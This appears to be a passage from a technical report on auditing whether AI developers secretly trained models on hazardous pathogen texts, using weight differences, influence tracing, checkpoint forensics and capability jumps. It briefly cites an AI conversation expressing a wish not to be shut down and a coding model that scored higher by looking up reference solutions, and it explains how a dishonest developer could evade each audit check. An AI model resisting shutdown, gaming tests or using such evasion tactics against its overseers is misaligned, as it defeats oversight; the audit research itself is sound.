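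It is sometimes possible to recover specific facts. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, had a fine-tuned model continue vague openings such as "The" or "In" while exaggerating its differences from the original model. The score for each possible next token is

score = (1 + β) × log(new probability) − β × log(old probability)

When β is 1, this means squaring the new model's probability and dividing by the original model's. Suppose the new model gives "pathogen" a probability of 2% and "weather" 10%, and the original model gave them 0.1% and 10%. The results are 0.4 for "pathogen" and 0.1 for "weather", so "pathogen" becomes four times as likely as "weather", although the new model gave it a lower probability. Another rule excludes tokens that have a very low probability under the new model.

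Brzozowski and colleagues applied this to 20 of the models with invented facts. For 16 of them, the generated text contained enough exact names, numbers or procedures to earn an average grade of at least 4 out of 5. The text also mentioned Dr. Elena Rodriguez, an invented expert whose name nobody had meant to plant. The language model that wrote the fine-tuning documents had used the name repeatedly, and it appeared in the output on all five subjects, including cakes and Roman concrete. In an audit, the auditor could search the declared data for a name like this. If it were missing, the developer would need to explain where the model had learned it.

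Other researchers work with the weight difference itself. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* describes training an add-on that lets a fine-tuned model answer questions such as what topic it was trained on. *Watch the Weights* (2025) presents evidence that the main directions of the weight difference correspond to what fine-tuning added.

These comparisons can also detect side effects of fine-tuning but miss the intended change. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a model that researchers had fine-tuned to assume that its user was female. Two comparison methods correctly reported side effects, which were shorter, less detailed answers and occasional failures, but neither found the assumption about gender.

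### Tracing an answer back to training documents

Influence tracing starts at the other end, with something the model says, and estimates which training documents made that answer more likely. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced a version called TracIn that needs only saved checkpoints:

influence = sum over checkpoints of learning rate × (document gradient · answer gradient)

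The formula follows from the rule for updating weights. A small training step on a document changes the weights by minus the learning rate times the document's gradient. The loss on the answer changes by the dot product of that weight change and the answer's gradient, so it falls by the learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients. The next table shows this calculation for a model with two weights, two checkpoints and two documents.

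| | At W1 | At W2 | Total influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.1 | 0.05 | |
| Gradient for the answer | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | |
| Gradient for document A | (3, 1) | (2, 0) | |
| Gradient for document B | (−1, 2) | (1, −3) | |
| Influence of A | 0.1 × 7 = 0.7 | 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Influence of B | 0.1 × 0 = 0 | 0.05 × (−2) = −0.1 | −0.1 |

By this estimate, training on document A lowered the loss on the answer by 0.8, and training on document B raised it by 0.1.

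Garima and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers. They gave 10% of the training images wrong labels and ranked every image by its influence on its own loss, which should be high for outliers. More than 80% of the mislabeled images were in the top fifth of the ranking, compared with less than half for two rival methods. For single steps of a small network, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.978.

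Checkpoints give a rougher estimate because the formula uses the gradients at a checkpoint instead of the gradients at the step when the model trained on the document. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, mentions this as a possible source of error. In the small run, the checkpoint and the training step can be almost 1,000 steps apart.

### How accurate tracing is for language models

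Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, traced the answers of a model with 8 billion weights back to passages in its entire pretraining dataset, which held 365 million passages, or 160 billion tokens. The plain dot product of gradients failed at this scale, partly because long, irrelevant passages tend to have large gradients. Their method, TrackStar, uses only the final checkpoint. It scales every gradient to the same length, compresses it, and gives less weight to components that all the questions share.

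They searched for the passages behind about 5,400 facts. For each fact, they checked whether any of the top ten passages stated it, and measured how much a single training step on a passage raised the probability of the answer.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Plain dot product | 1.5% | 0.04 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |
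| Keyword search | 84.5% | 0.83 points |

TrackStar was better than keyword search at finding passages that affect the model, but worse at finding passages that state a fact. Many of the influential passages did not state the fact. Some mentioned only the person or place it was about, and others made a common answer such as "English" more likely in general.

The compressed gradients took up 87 terabytes. At the same rate, a dataset of 10 trillion tokens would need about 5,400 terabytes, and tracing the answer across several checkpoints would multiply that figure. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls the classical influence calculation intractable at its scale. It searches for similar texts instead and doesn't claim that they caused the answer.

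Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured accuracy directly. They removed one example from one training step, repeated the rest of the training, and compared the real effect with the estimate. Unlike TracIn, their method follows the example's effect through all later steps. The table gives the correlation between the estimated and real rankings, where 1 would be perfect. The ranges cover different learning rates.

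| Model | Estimate accounts for the optimizer | Estimate assumes plain gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, further pretraining | 0.73–0.84 | 0.37–0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuning | 0.28–0.67 | 0.16–0.33 |

An auditor with the full training state could account for the optimizer. But the estimates were worse at higher learning rates and, in tests on small image networks, for examples followed by more training. Pretraining uses higher learning rates than these short runs and continues for longer. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also cites several recent studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the effects of removing or reweighting data in language models.

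Some attribution methods also find a smaller share of the right documents when many documents teach the same fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught invented facts to a model with 4 billion weights, so they knew exactly which documents were responsible. A method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when one document taught each fact, but less than 10% when 50 differently worded documents did. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%, and the other gradient methods, including TracIn, did poorly throughout.

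Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to averaging over all of a document's tokens, which dilutes the signal from the few that carry the fact. The usual loss makes this worse because its gradient is multiplied by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives a token. For a fact that the model has learned well, with *p* at 0.99, this cuts the gradient to a hundredth of its size. In one test with 50 documents per fact, removing this factor and counting only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised the share of the right documents that the simplest method found from 1% to 100%.

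The improvement is large, though the answers were single tokens and the facts came from fine-tuning. On an outside benchmark of real facts, removing the highest-ranked documents and retraining the model lowered accuracy by at most 46%, so the model had evidently learned many of those facts from other sources.

### A hazardous answer that no declared document explains

Influence tracing ranks only documents that the auditor already has. The auditor could compute scores for the regulator's copies of the pathogen texts, but a high score would not show that the developer used them. Garima and colleagues point out that the formula also works for a document that was never in the training data, in which case it estimates the effect the document would have had at each checkpoint. A text about growing a pathogen will probably score highly for an answer about growing that pathogen, whether or not the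 developer trained on the text.

Hidden documents could therefore show up only indirectly, when the model gives a correct hazardous answer that no declared document seems to explain. A theorem in the TracIn paper suggests a way to measure this. If the auditor measures the real change in loss at every step, the influences of all the training examples add up to the total fall in loss on the answer. Suppose the loss falls from 5.0 at W6 to 3.5 at W7, and the declared documents account for only 0.4 of that fall. Undeclared training must then have produced the remaining 1.1.

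This bookkeeping is exact only if the auditor has the weights at every step. With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the gap could just as well come from errors in the estimate. An auditor who replays the segment to get the missing weights can find the mismatch without influence tracing.

Without that bookkeeping, an unexplained answer is weak evidence. Chang and colleagues had the complete training data, yet TrackStar's top ten results contained no supporting passage for 48.5% of the facts. If hidden training always left an answer unexplained, such an answer would be only about twice as likely from a dishonest developer as from an honest one. With keyword search, which found no supporting passage for 15.5% of the facts, it would be about six times as likely. Many unexplained answers would be stronger evidence, unless they all had the same innocent cause.

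Generalization is one such cause, because a model can sometimes work out a fact that no training document states. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and an unnamed one, and the model could then identify the city as Paris and answer questions about its food. The researchers were concerned that a model might likewise infer hazardous knowledge that a filter had removed, for example by combining descriptions of standard laboratory protocols. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complex patterns.

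An output is hard to trace to its training data when many documents each contribute a little and none stands out. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) found that this becomes more common as models get larger. One of its examples was a conversation in which an AI system expressed a wish not to be shut down. The most influential texts for a model with 810 million weights shared short phrases with the conversation, while those for a model with 52 billion weights shared little wording and were related to it more abstractly. Long answers are even harder to trace. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) notes that open-ended text can combine facts and style in ways that match no single training example.

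Filtering also complicates the audit. An honest developer has removed the documents that state hazardous facts outright, so most of the hazardous knowledge its model still has will lack an obvious source in the declared data. Ordinary facts aren't a fair comparison, because the declared data still contains the documents that state them.

A model might deduce a general principle of virology from permitted textbooks, but it is unlikely to deduce an arbitrary detail, such as a catalog number or the name of an invented expert. If the model reliably produces several such details and a thorough search of the declared data finds none of them, generalization is a poor explanation. The auditor would need to know that the details are correct, or at least that they come from a real document, since language models make details up. A high score from a supposedly filtered model would also need explaining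 if the model were about the size of the one in *Deep Ignorance*, which could only guess at the harder questions.

### Training on one subject and text diluted in pretraining

These methods would be most useful against a developer that finished pretraining honestly and then secretly fine-tuned the model on texts about pathogens. Comparing the checkpoints from before and after the fine-tuning might well reveal the subject of those texts. The two checkpoints don't have to be close together. In one test, Minder and colleagues compared fine-tuned chatbots with the models as they were before chat training, and the agent identified the invented facts about as well as it had earlier. But the narrow training came last in that test, so the result doesn't show what happens when a lot of other training follows.

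Pretraining dilutes the evidence much more. Segment 7 of the small run has 20 declared documents for every pathogen text, ten times the highest ratio that Kocher and colleagues tested. If the developer of the frontier run spread 300 million hazardous tokens evenly over it, the ratio would be about 33,000 to one. Almost all of the weight change between two checkpoints would then reflect the declared data, and so would any subject the auditor inferred from it. A jump in test scores or an unusual change in the embedding rows of rare technical tokens might be easier to notice.

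Replay could remove much of this dilution. After repeating segment 7 with the declared documents, the auditor has two versions of W7, one reported and one replayed, both trained on those documents. If replay is exact, they differ only because of whatever the developer left out of the record. The auditor could apply SELECT, or the comparisons of activations and predictions, to these two versions instead of to W6 and W7. Nobody appears to have tried this.

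It might work well if the developer packed the pathogen texts into 50 consecutive batches near the end of the segment, because that would resemble a short stage of narrow fine-tuning. The result is harder to predict if the developer put a few texts in every batch. The auditor can subtract the effect of the declared documents, but training on those documents also kept the model from developing the constant bias toward one subject that makes the subject of narrow fine-tuning easy to infer.

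## Observation of publicly released checkpoint series

A few open research projects publish both their checkpoints and their training data, so anyone can check the files against the documentation. Most of this checking has involved EleutherAI's Pythia models. EleutherAI lists 154 checkpoints for each model: the starting weights, ten from the first 512 steps, and one for every 1,000 steps after that. It trained each model size on both the standard version of the Pile dataset and a version with duplicates removed. According to the *Pythia-6.9B* model card, EleutherAI later retrained all the models to correct discrepancies in the settings, so several releases exist. Some of the records turned out to be wrong. Nothing suggests that anyone meant to deceive, so these cases show that a false record can go unnoticed for a long time even when nobody is hiding it.

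### Checkpoint files with the wrong weights

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, studied how information develops inside six Pythia models during training. Before using a file, Xun computed a hash of its weights and required every checkpoint of a model to have a different hash. Training keeps changing the weights, so if two distant steps have the same hash, at least one file is wrong. The standard model with 2.8 billion weights failed this check because files with different step labels held identical weights. Checking the file sizes or loading the files would not have revealed the problem. Xun used an intact version instead.

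Xun cites two other reports as confirmation. One, on Pythia's GitHub page in March 2026, said that the files for steps 0 to 6,300 were identical. The other, *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* (Li, 2026), traced five releases of the model.

| Release | Standard model | Deduplicated model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | No noticeable problem | No noticeable problem |
| 3 | Every checkpoint is a copy of the final one from the first release | Same fault |
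| 4 | All checkpoints are identical and nearly match the deduplicated model's final one | No noticeable problem |
| 5 | Some files have the fault of release 4, and others copy the deduplicated model at the same step | No noticeable problem |

Comparing hashes within one series would miss the copies in release 5 that come from the same step of the other model, because those files differ from step to step. An auditor would have to compare them with the other model's files. A dishonest developer could also give a copied file a new hash by altering a single weight.

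Li used cosine similarity, which such a change would barely affect. It is 1 when two lists of weights point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. It was above 0.99 for the near-copies in release 4 and about 0.45 for the standard and deduplicated models in release 2. Li wrote in February 2026 that EleutherAI was fixing the corrupt files.

### A model trained on the wrong dataset

The deduplicated model with 2.8 billion weights has intact files, but its data record is probably false. Lesci and colleagues excluded this size from their 2024 study because they found a potential mismatch between its checkpoints and the data order. The likely cause is a mislabeled dataset, which Kuditipudi and colleagues later found with their test of training order. The table compares their p-values for this model and three others. A tiny p-value indicates a match.

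| Released model | Standard order | Deduplicated order |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 billion, deduplicated, current release | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶⁰ | 0.91 |
| 2.8 billion, deduplicated, earlier release | 0.73 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷⁹ |
| 1.4 billion, deduplicated | 0.96 | 5.4 × 10⁻²³ |
| 12 billion, deduplicated | 0.93 | 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁵⁸ |

The earlier release matches its declared dataset, so the mistake probably happened when EleutherAI retrained the model.

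Li checked this by replaying the training from the released step 0, once on each dataset, and measuring how far each resulting model was from the released checkpoint. With 16 chips, the distance was 2.36 for the standard dataset and 2.63 for the deduplicated one. The standard dataset also gave the smaller distance in every other setup where Li tried both. Li called the evidence "convincing but not conclusive," because none of the replays matched the checkpoint exactly. EleutherAI had divided the work among 64 chips, and dividing it differently changes the rounding.

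As a control, Li repeated the test with the deduplicated 70-million-parameter model, whose record nobody doubts, and this time the declared dataset came closer.

| Steps replayed | Distance with the declared dataset | Distance with the other dataset | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3.89 | 5.06 | 30% |
| 512 | 38.11 | 42.33 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 113.34 | 121.67 | 7% |

The gap grew, but the error from replaying on different hardware grew faster. After 1,000 steps, the normal interval between Pythia checkpoints, using the wrong dataset throughout added only 7% to the distance. An auditor with hardware this different from the developer's would have little chance of noticing a few hidden batches.

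### Starting weights that changed after step 0

Tang and colleagues found another set of errors while choosing models for their experiments on subliminal learning. The errors were in PolyPythias, a collection of retrained Pythia models. Three "weight-seed" models with 160 million weights were supposed to combine new starting weights with the original data order. Three "data-seed" models were supposed to do the reverse.

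At step 0, the random starting weights of the weight-seed models differed from the original Pythia model's by about √2 times their length, as expected for independent random vectors of equal length, which are almost at right angles to each other. The first update has a learning rate of zero, so the weights at step 1 should have been the same as at step 0. Instead, they exactly matched the original model's, so something had replaced the new starting weights with the old ones.

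The next update was also odd. With the same weights and the same data, the change from step 1 to step 2 should have been nearly the same as in the original run, but the cosine similarity was only 0.67. Tang and colleagues suspected the optimizer's running averages:

1. The software computed the first gradient at the new starting weights. This gradient entered the running averages, although the weights did not move.
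2. The original weights then replaced the new ones, but the running averages stayed.
3. The next update therefore combined a gradient from the original weights with one left over from the discarded weights.

The test used one set of weights for which the gradient could be calculated exactly. In all three models, the update predicted from the leftover gradient had a cosine similarity of 0.997 with the real update.

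The weight-seed models are therefore slightly disturbed reruns of the original. By the end of training, they were about as far from the original as the data-seed models were, so measuring the distance between final weights would not have shown how similar their training had been. The data-seed models share the original's starting weights, but their data orders don't match the ones claimed for them. Tang and colleagues trained replacement models for their study.

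An auditor who only recomputed the starting weights from a declared seed, as Choi and colleagues propose, could have accepted W0 here even though training began from other weights. Replaying the first few steps would have exposed the switch.

### What an unseen token's embedding shows

To confirm that the finished models descended from the replaced weights, Tang and colleagues looked at the embedding matrix. This matrix has a row of numbers for every token in the model's vocabulary, and the model looks up a row whenever that token appears in its input. If a token is absent from a batch, its row gets no gradient from the data. The row changes only through weight decay, a setting that shrinks weights slightly at each step:

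new row = old row × (1 − learning rate × decay rate)

The matrix also has padding rows, which belong to no token. They should shrink throughout training without changing direction. In the weight-seed models, each padding row at the end of training had a cosine similarity of more than 0.999999997 with the same row at step 1.

Embedding rows for rare tokens contain information about the training data. Most of Pythia's tokens appear in the very first batch, but a few do not, and different data orders leave different tokens unseen at the early checkpoints. Tang and colleagues compared two models by dividing the number of tokens unseen in both by the number unseen in at least one. The result is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have no token in common. They checked their method of identifying unseen tokens against the training data and found it accurate except in one early interval, where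 some updates were too small for the 16-bit files to record.

An auditor could look for undeclared text in a similar way. Suppose the small run's vocabulary has a single token for "centrifugation," and the word does not occur in the documents declared for segment 7. The token's row at W6, shortened to two numbers, is (0.800, −0.600). With a constant learning rate of 0.0005 and a decay rate of 0.1, 1,000 steps multiply the row by about 0.951.

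| | Row at W7 | First number, W7 ÷ W6 | Second number, W7 ÷ W6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token not seen | (0.761, −0.571) | 0.951 | 0.951 |
| Token seen | (0.790, −0.520) | 0.988 | 0.867 |

Weight decay cannot produce the second result, because it shrinks both numbers by the same factor. The auditor would first have to check that the token did not appear at the end of segment 6, because the optimizer's running averages can keep changing a row for some time after the model has seen the token. The auditor would then have evidence of undeclared text, and a hint of its subject, without replaying any training or having a copy of the text.

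The method fails in several common situations:

- Some models use the same matrix to read tokens and to predict them. Every row then gets a gradient at every step, because training lowers the scores of all the wrong tokens.
- Tokenizers split most technical terms into pieces, and those pieces also occur in ordinary words. "Centrifugation" might become "centrif," "ug" and "ation," and the declared data would probably contain all three.
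- Over a long interval, the declared data will contain almost every token. A Pythia model trains on about 2 billion tokens between regular checkpoints, so the test of data order depended on the extra checkpoints from the first 512 steps.

A developer could also erase the trace by overwriting the row with a correctly shrunken copy before saving the checkpoint. Even without such tampering, an unchanged row is weak evidence of honesty, because the hidden documents may contain only tokens that appear in the declared data.

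### Counting steps with padding rows

Padding rows also reflect how much training took place. Tang and colleagues noticed that these rows had shrunk more in some of their retrained models than in others. This happened because two versions of the training software lowered the learning rate on different schedules. The learning rates in the newer version added up to about 6% more over the whole run.

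Extra steps would have a similar effect. With the settings in the example above, the 50 extra batches of pathogen texts in segment 7 would shrink a padding row to 0.949 of its earlier length instead of 0.951. The difference is small, but a model has many such numbers to average, and the test works however far apart the checkpoints are. The test would detect nothing if the developer mixed the texts into existing batches or substituted them for declared documents. A developer who knew about the test could also rescale the rows. Nobody appears to have tried the test in an audit.

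### Disputes over training from scratch

Outsiders have also questioned whether some companies trained their models from scratch. In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's open-weights model Qwen 2.5 14B. The group based its claim on a strong correlation between statistics of the two models' attention weights. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim and said that it had not built the model by further training another company's model.

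A resemblance between finished models is hard to interpret because similar designs and data can make separately trained models alike. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that such models can behave more alike than a model and its own derivative. Their test of training order avoids this problem. Six models that had not trained on either Pythia data order, including Llama 3 and several OLMo models, all had p-values of at least 0.1. Alibaba could apply the test to Pangu using the order of Qwen's training data. If it did not want to reveal all of that data, it could let outsiders run the test on part of it, such as the Wikipedia articles in the order Qwen saw them.

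Huawei's early checkpoints would be more direct evidence. A model with random weights and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.8, the natural logarithm of 50,000, because it gives every token roughly the same probability. A model that began as a copy of Qwen would probably predict text much better from the start. The starting weights alone would not be enough, since the PolyPythias files show that a run can continue from different ones. An auditor would need the full training state for the first few checkpoints to replay the steps between them, and the rest of the series to confirm that this run led to the released model. Without the rest of the series, Huawei could train a new model for a few thousand steps and present its checkpoints as the beginning of Pangu.

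### No known case of hidden hazardous training

The errors in the Pythia and PolyPythias records appear to be honest mistakes, and the Pangu dispute concerns where a model came from. There seems to be no public case of someone using checkpoints to catch a developer training on hazardous documents it claimed to have excluded. This is weak evidence that no developer has done so, because outsiders have had few chances to check. The large companies whose filtering claims matter most do not publish their checkpoints and training data.

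The Pythia error was also far easier to find than a hidden addition would be, because it involved an entire dataset and anyone could download the checkpoints and both versions of the data. Even so, researchers used the 2.8-billion-weight model for about two years before Kuditipudi and colleagues identified the likely mistake.

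## Observation of capability jumps between checkpoints

An auditor can give the same test to every checkpoint and see how the score changes during training. Suppose a model answers 30% of questions about dangerous pathogens correctly at one checkpoint and 38% at the next, and the auditor finds nothing in the declared data that explains the rise. The auditor might conclude that the developer trained on undeclared hazardous text in between. That conclusion is weaker the more often honest developers' models show similar jumps.

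### What a jump is worth as evidence

The calculation uses odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = share of dishonest runs with an unexplained jump ÷ share of honest runs with one

Suppose the auditor initially puts the probability of hidden training at 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19, and 60% of runs with hidden training would show a jump of 8 points or more. The numbers are invented.

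| Honest runs with such a jump | Likelihood ratio | Chance of hidden training after seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 | 76% |
| 5% | 12 | 39% |
| 20% | 3 | 14% |
| 60% | 1 | 5% |

The likelihood ratios depend mainly on the share of honest runs that show a jump. Even if every dishonest run showed one, the ratios would rise by only two thirds.

The shares refer to whole runs, and a long run has many chances to produce a jump. If each honest segment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an unexplained jump, about 39% of honest runs with 500 segments will have at least one. An auditor who tests several hazardous subjects is even more likely to find one.

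Auditors would also find it hard to establish that jumps are rare in honest runs. If an auditor examined fifty honest runs and saw no jumps, the true share of honest runs with a jump could still be almost 6%, at the 95% confidence level. Nobody could afford fifty training runs of a frontier model for this purpose.

### Ordinary variation between checkpoints

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measured how much scores vary over the last 30 checkpoints, spaced 1,000 steps apart, of four OLMo 2 models. The table gives the standard deviation as a percentage of the average score.

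| Test | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| MMLU (general and professional knowledge) | 1.0% | 2.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 2.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 15.3% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 2.4% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.4% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 3.7% |

For a model that scores 50% on a knowledge test, a relative variation of 1.2% is 0.6 points. The difference between two checkpoints varies by √2 times as much, or about 0.85 points. A rise of 8 points would be far outside the noise, but a rise of 2 points or more would occur by chance in about 1% of segments, or about five times in a run with 500 segments.

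A test of one hazardous subject will probably be noisier than these large benchmarks (standard tests). *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports that, for models with 3 billion weights, an average over many tests differed by only 0.5 points among three random seeds. But *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes repeated fine-tuning runs that differed only in their seed. On a single test of 1,000 questions, the spread between their scores was about twice the 3.4-point margin of error expected for a test of that length.

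Yes-or-no tests can be especially misleading. *Olmo 3* (2025) explains that its developers dropped such tests because models usually swung between giving the more common answer and the less common one. If "yes" is correct for 60% of the questions, a model that switches from always answering "no" to always answering "yes" gains 20 percentage points without learning anything.

### Jumps without a change in the data

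A test's scoring can make steady progress look like a jump. Suppose an answer has ten steps and earns credit only if all ten are right. If the model's chance of getting each step right rises from 80% to 90%, its chance of getting credit rises from 11% to 35%.

Some researchers have argued that sudden gains in ability are mostly artifacts of scoring that gives no partial credit. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that scoring is not the whole explanation. They took a language model with 0.5 billion weights, replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights, and trained it on mixtures of news and MMLU questions, using 80 random seeds for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the data, the models split into two groups. One scored near zero because it had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, and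 the other scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. The two groups were still distinct when Zhao and colleagues measured loss, which gives partial credit.

The same data can therefore produce one model that has a skill and another that lacks it. This experiment compared finished models, but a model that learned the format partway through training would presumably show a sudden rise in its score. In the experiment, a larger model, with 1.5 billion weights, learned the format with every seed.

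*Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the video company Bilibili, gives the clearest example of an unexplained jump in one run. A model with 1.9 billion weights scored around 26% on MMLU and 27% on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, throughout its first trillion tokens of training. Over the next 200 billion tokens, its scores rose to about 33% and 36%, although the data mixture and the learning rate had not changed. The developers say they cannot yet explain the rise. Since both scores started close to chance, the model may simply have learned the multiple-choice format. The rise took about 50,000 steps, so it would look less abrupt to an auditor with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps.

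This rise of 7 to 9 points is about as large as the 8-point difference in *Deep Ignorance* between a model trained on unfiltered data and one trained on strongly filtered data. An auditor who treated every unexplained gain of that size as proof of hidden data would have accused Bilibili's developers, though nothing in their report suggests that they hid anything.

The effect of existing data can also change during training. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) compared models' accuracy on a task with how often the relevant terms appeared in the training data. In models with at least 2.8 billion weights, the two became correlated only after 65,000 steps, or 45% of the way through training. A model may therefore start to benefit from rare permitted biology texts without the developer adding new data.

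Some evidence suggests that honest runs are usually regular. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared fifty runs, ten for each of five model sizes. Accuracy began to improve at around step 1,000 regardless of size or seed. Only two runs ended with unusual accuracy for their size, and both had gone through sudden spikes in loss. But the largest models had 410 million weights, and on the four hardest tests models of every size did no better than guessing. The results therefore provide little evidence about when a large model learns difficult biology.

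### The last phase of training

Scores often rise quickly near the end of pretraining, for reasons the developer declares. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a stage called mid-training, in which developers switch to specialized data while lowering the learning rate to zero. Either change can raise scores.

Li and colleagues separated part of the effect by continuing training from one checkpoint in two ways while the learning rate fell. One version used natural text with a larger share of books, papers and encyclopedias. The other used the same mixture plus 7% instruction data (requests paired with good responses). Scores rose sharply in both versions but ended at different levels.

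| Test | Without instruction data | With 7% instruction data |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.8% | 51.2% |
| C-Eval | 43.6% | 52.4% |
| GSM8K | 12.8% | 28.9% |
| HellaSwag (choosing the likely continuation of a text) | 63.2% | 57.8% |

Some developers also include material based on the tests themselves. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists paraphrased training questions from 25 standard benchmarks among the data for its last phase. An auditor can attribute the resulting gains to this declared data, but will find it hard to judge whether it accounts for all of them. This makes it easier for a dishonest developer to hide undeclared text at the end of training, when the text is most likely to last in the model and a jump in scores is least surprising.

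### Jumps that researchers caused

Secretly adding test questions to training data can raise a model's benchmark scores substantially. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues took a partly trained 7-billion-weight OLMo model and trained it on four benchmarks, using each question four times. Its accuracy on them rose by an average of 17 percentage points. They then trained it on ordinary data for 25,000 steps (13% of the remaining training), and 87% of the gain disappeared.

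The effect also depends on how much other data the model trains on. Bordt and colleagues spread 12 copies of each question over the training of a model with 124 million weights. Accuracy rose by 18 points when the model trained on about 40 tokens per weight, but they could no longer detect a gain at about 300.

Test questions are an extreme case, because the model can memorize the answers that the auditor will check. Hazardous documents would probably raise scores less per token. A faulty test can also produce a gain of similar size. *EvoTrainer* (2026) describes a coding model that scored 48.8% when it could look up reference solutions in the history of the files it was working on, and 31.0% after its developers blocked access to that history.

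| Cause | Test | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown, with the data mixture unchanged (Li and colleagues) | C-Eval | about 9 |
| Declared instruction data (Li and colleagues) | GSM8K | 16 |
| Inserted test questions (Bordt and colleagues) | Average of four benchmarks | 17 |
| Solutions left where the model could find them (*EvoTrainer*) | Coding tasks | 18 |

An auditor cannot identify the cause of a gain from its size alone, but how long it lasts may help. A gain from random noise should disappear at the next checkpoint, one from a concentrated dose of hidden text should fade over thousands of steps, and one from a newly learned skill should usually last.

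Nobody appears to have tested this inference in a blind audit, where someone must use the runs' scores to identify which ones contain hidden data. Bordt and colleagues came closest, but they knew what they had inserted and when. Without such a test, neither share in the likelihood ratio has a measured value.

### A fairer comparison

An auditor can control for some innocent causes of a jump by comparing scores on hazardous and harmless subjects at the same checkpoints. If the score on pathogen questions rises by 8 points and the score on other biology questions rises by 6, only 2 points are specific to pathogens. A falling learning rate or a newly learned answer format should affect both scores similarly, provided the tests use the same format and are equally difficult.

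The comparison's reliability depends on how well the subjects match. Niu and colleagues recommend that auditors who look for particular documents check whether their conclusions hold with other plausible comparison groups, and the same precaution makes sense here. The questions also need checking for overlap, because Bordt and colleagues found near-duplicate questions or questions that gave away the answers to others in all the common benchmarks they examined.

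Measuring loss instead of the share of correct answers reduces the noise. Heineman and colleagues calculated the loss on the correct answer to each question, divided by the answer's length. Their signal-to-noise ratio divides the largest difference between models trained on different datasets by the variation between checkpoints of one model, both relative to the average score. Switching to loss raised the ratio for models with 1 billion weights from 9.8 to 35.9 on MMLU and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of short programming exercises. These models differed in their whole training datasets, so the ratios do not show how well loss would reveal a small hidden addition.

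The auditor must measure loss on the same text at every checkpoint, because loss on the current training text can jump when that text changes. For example, *MiniLingua* (2025) attributes a sharp drop in loss over the last 10% of training to a larger share of high-quality text that is easier to predict.

The auditor would do better still to predict the curve from the declared data before looking at the real one. If the developer really removed most pathogen texts, its model should improve less on pathogen questions than on other biology. Equal improvement on both could then be suspicious, even though a simple comparison would show no difference. Writing the prediction down first also prevents the auditor from choosing a threshold to fit the observed jump.

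Two results suggest that such predictions are possible. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained five small models with different seeds and data orders and tracked their loss on a million individual tokens. The loss on a single token often jumped even while the average loss fell smoothly, but the jumps were similar in all five runs. A token's curve in one run was typically closer to its curve in another run than to the curves of 99.9% of other tokens.

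Heineman and colleagues used models with up to 1 billion weights to predict the final benchmark results of a model with 13 billion. Their prediction for MMLU was off by 4.3% when they used accuracy and by 0.4% when they used loss. Using loss improved the predictions for 73% of the benchmarks, but it raised the error for a set of quiz-show questions from 3.5% to 18.6%. They predicted only final results, so an auditor would still have to show that the method works for earlier checkpoints.

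An auditor can also use a jump to choose which segment to replay. If the replayed model makes the same jump after training only on the declared data, hidden data in that segment was not needed to produce it. If an accurate replay does not reproduce the jump, the auditor has much stronger evidence of hidden data than test scores alone would give.

### Hidden training without a jump

A smooth score curve is weak evidence of honesty, because a developer can add hazardous text slowly. If hidden text raises a score by 10 points in total and the developer spreads that text evenly over 500 segments, the average gain per segment is 0.02 points, far below the noise in the score.

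The developer may lose nothing by spreading the text out over training. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) compares four schedules for adding specialized data, all with the same average share. The share stayed constant, rose from zero, fell to zero by the end, or fell to zero halfway through. Final MMLU scores ranged only from 39.96% to 40.17%. Bordt and colleagues found that repeated test questions had the largest effect when the copies were spread as evenly as possible over training.

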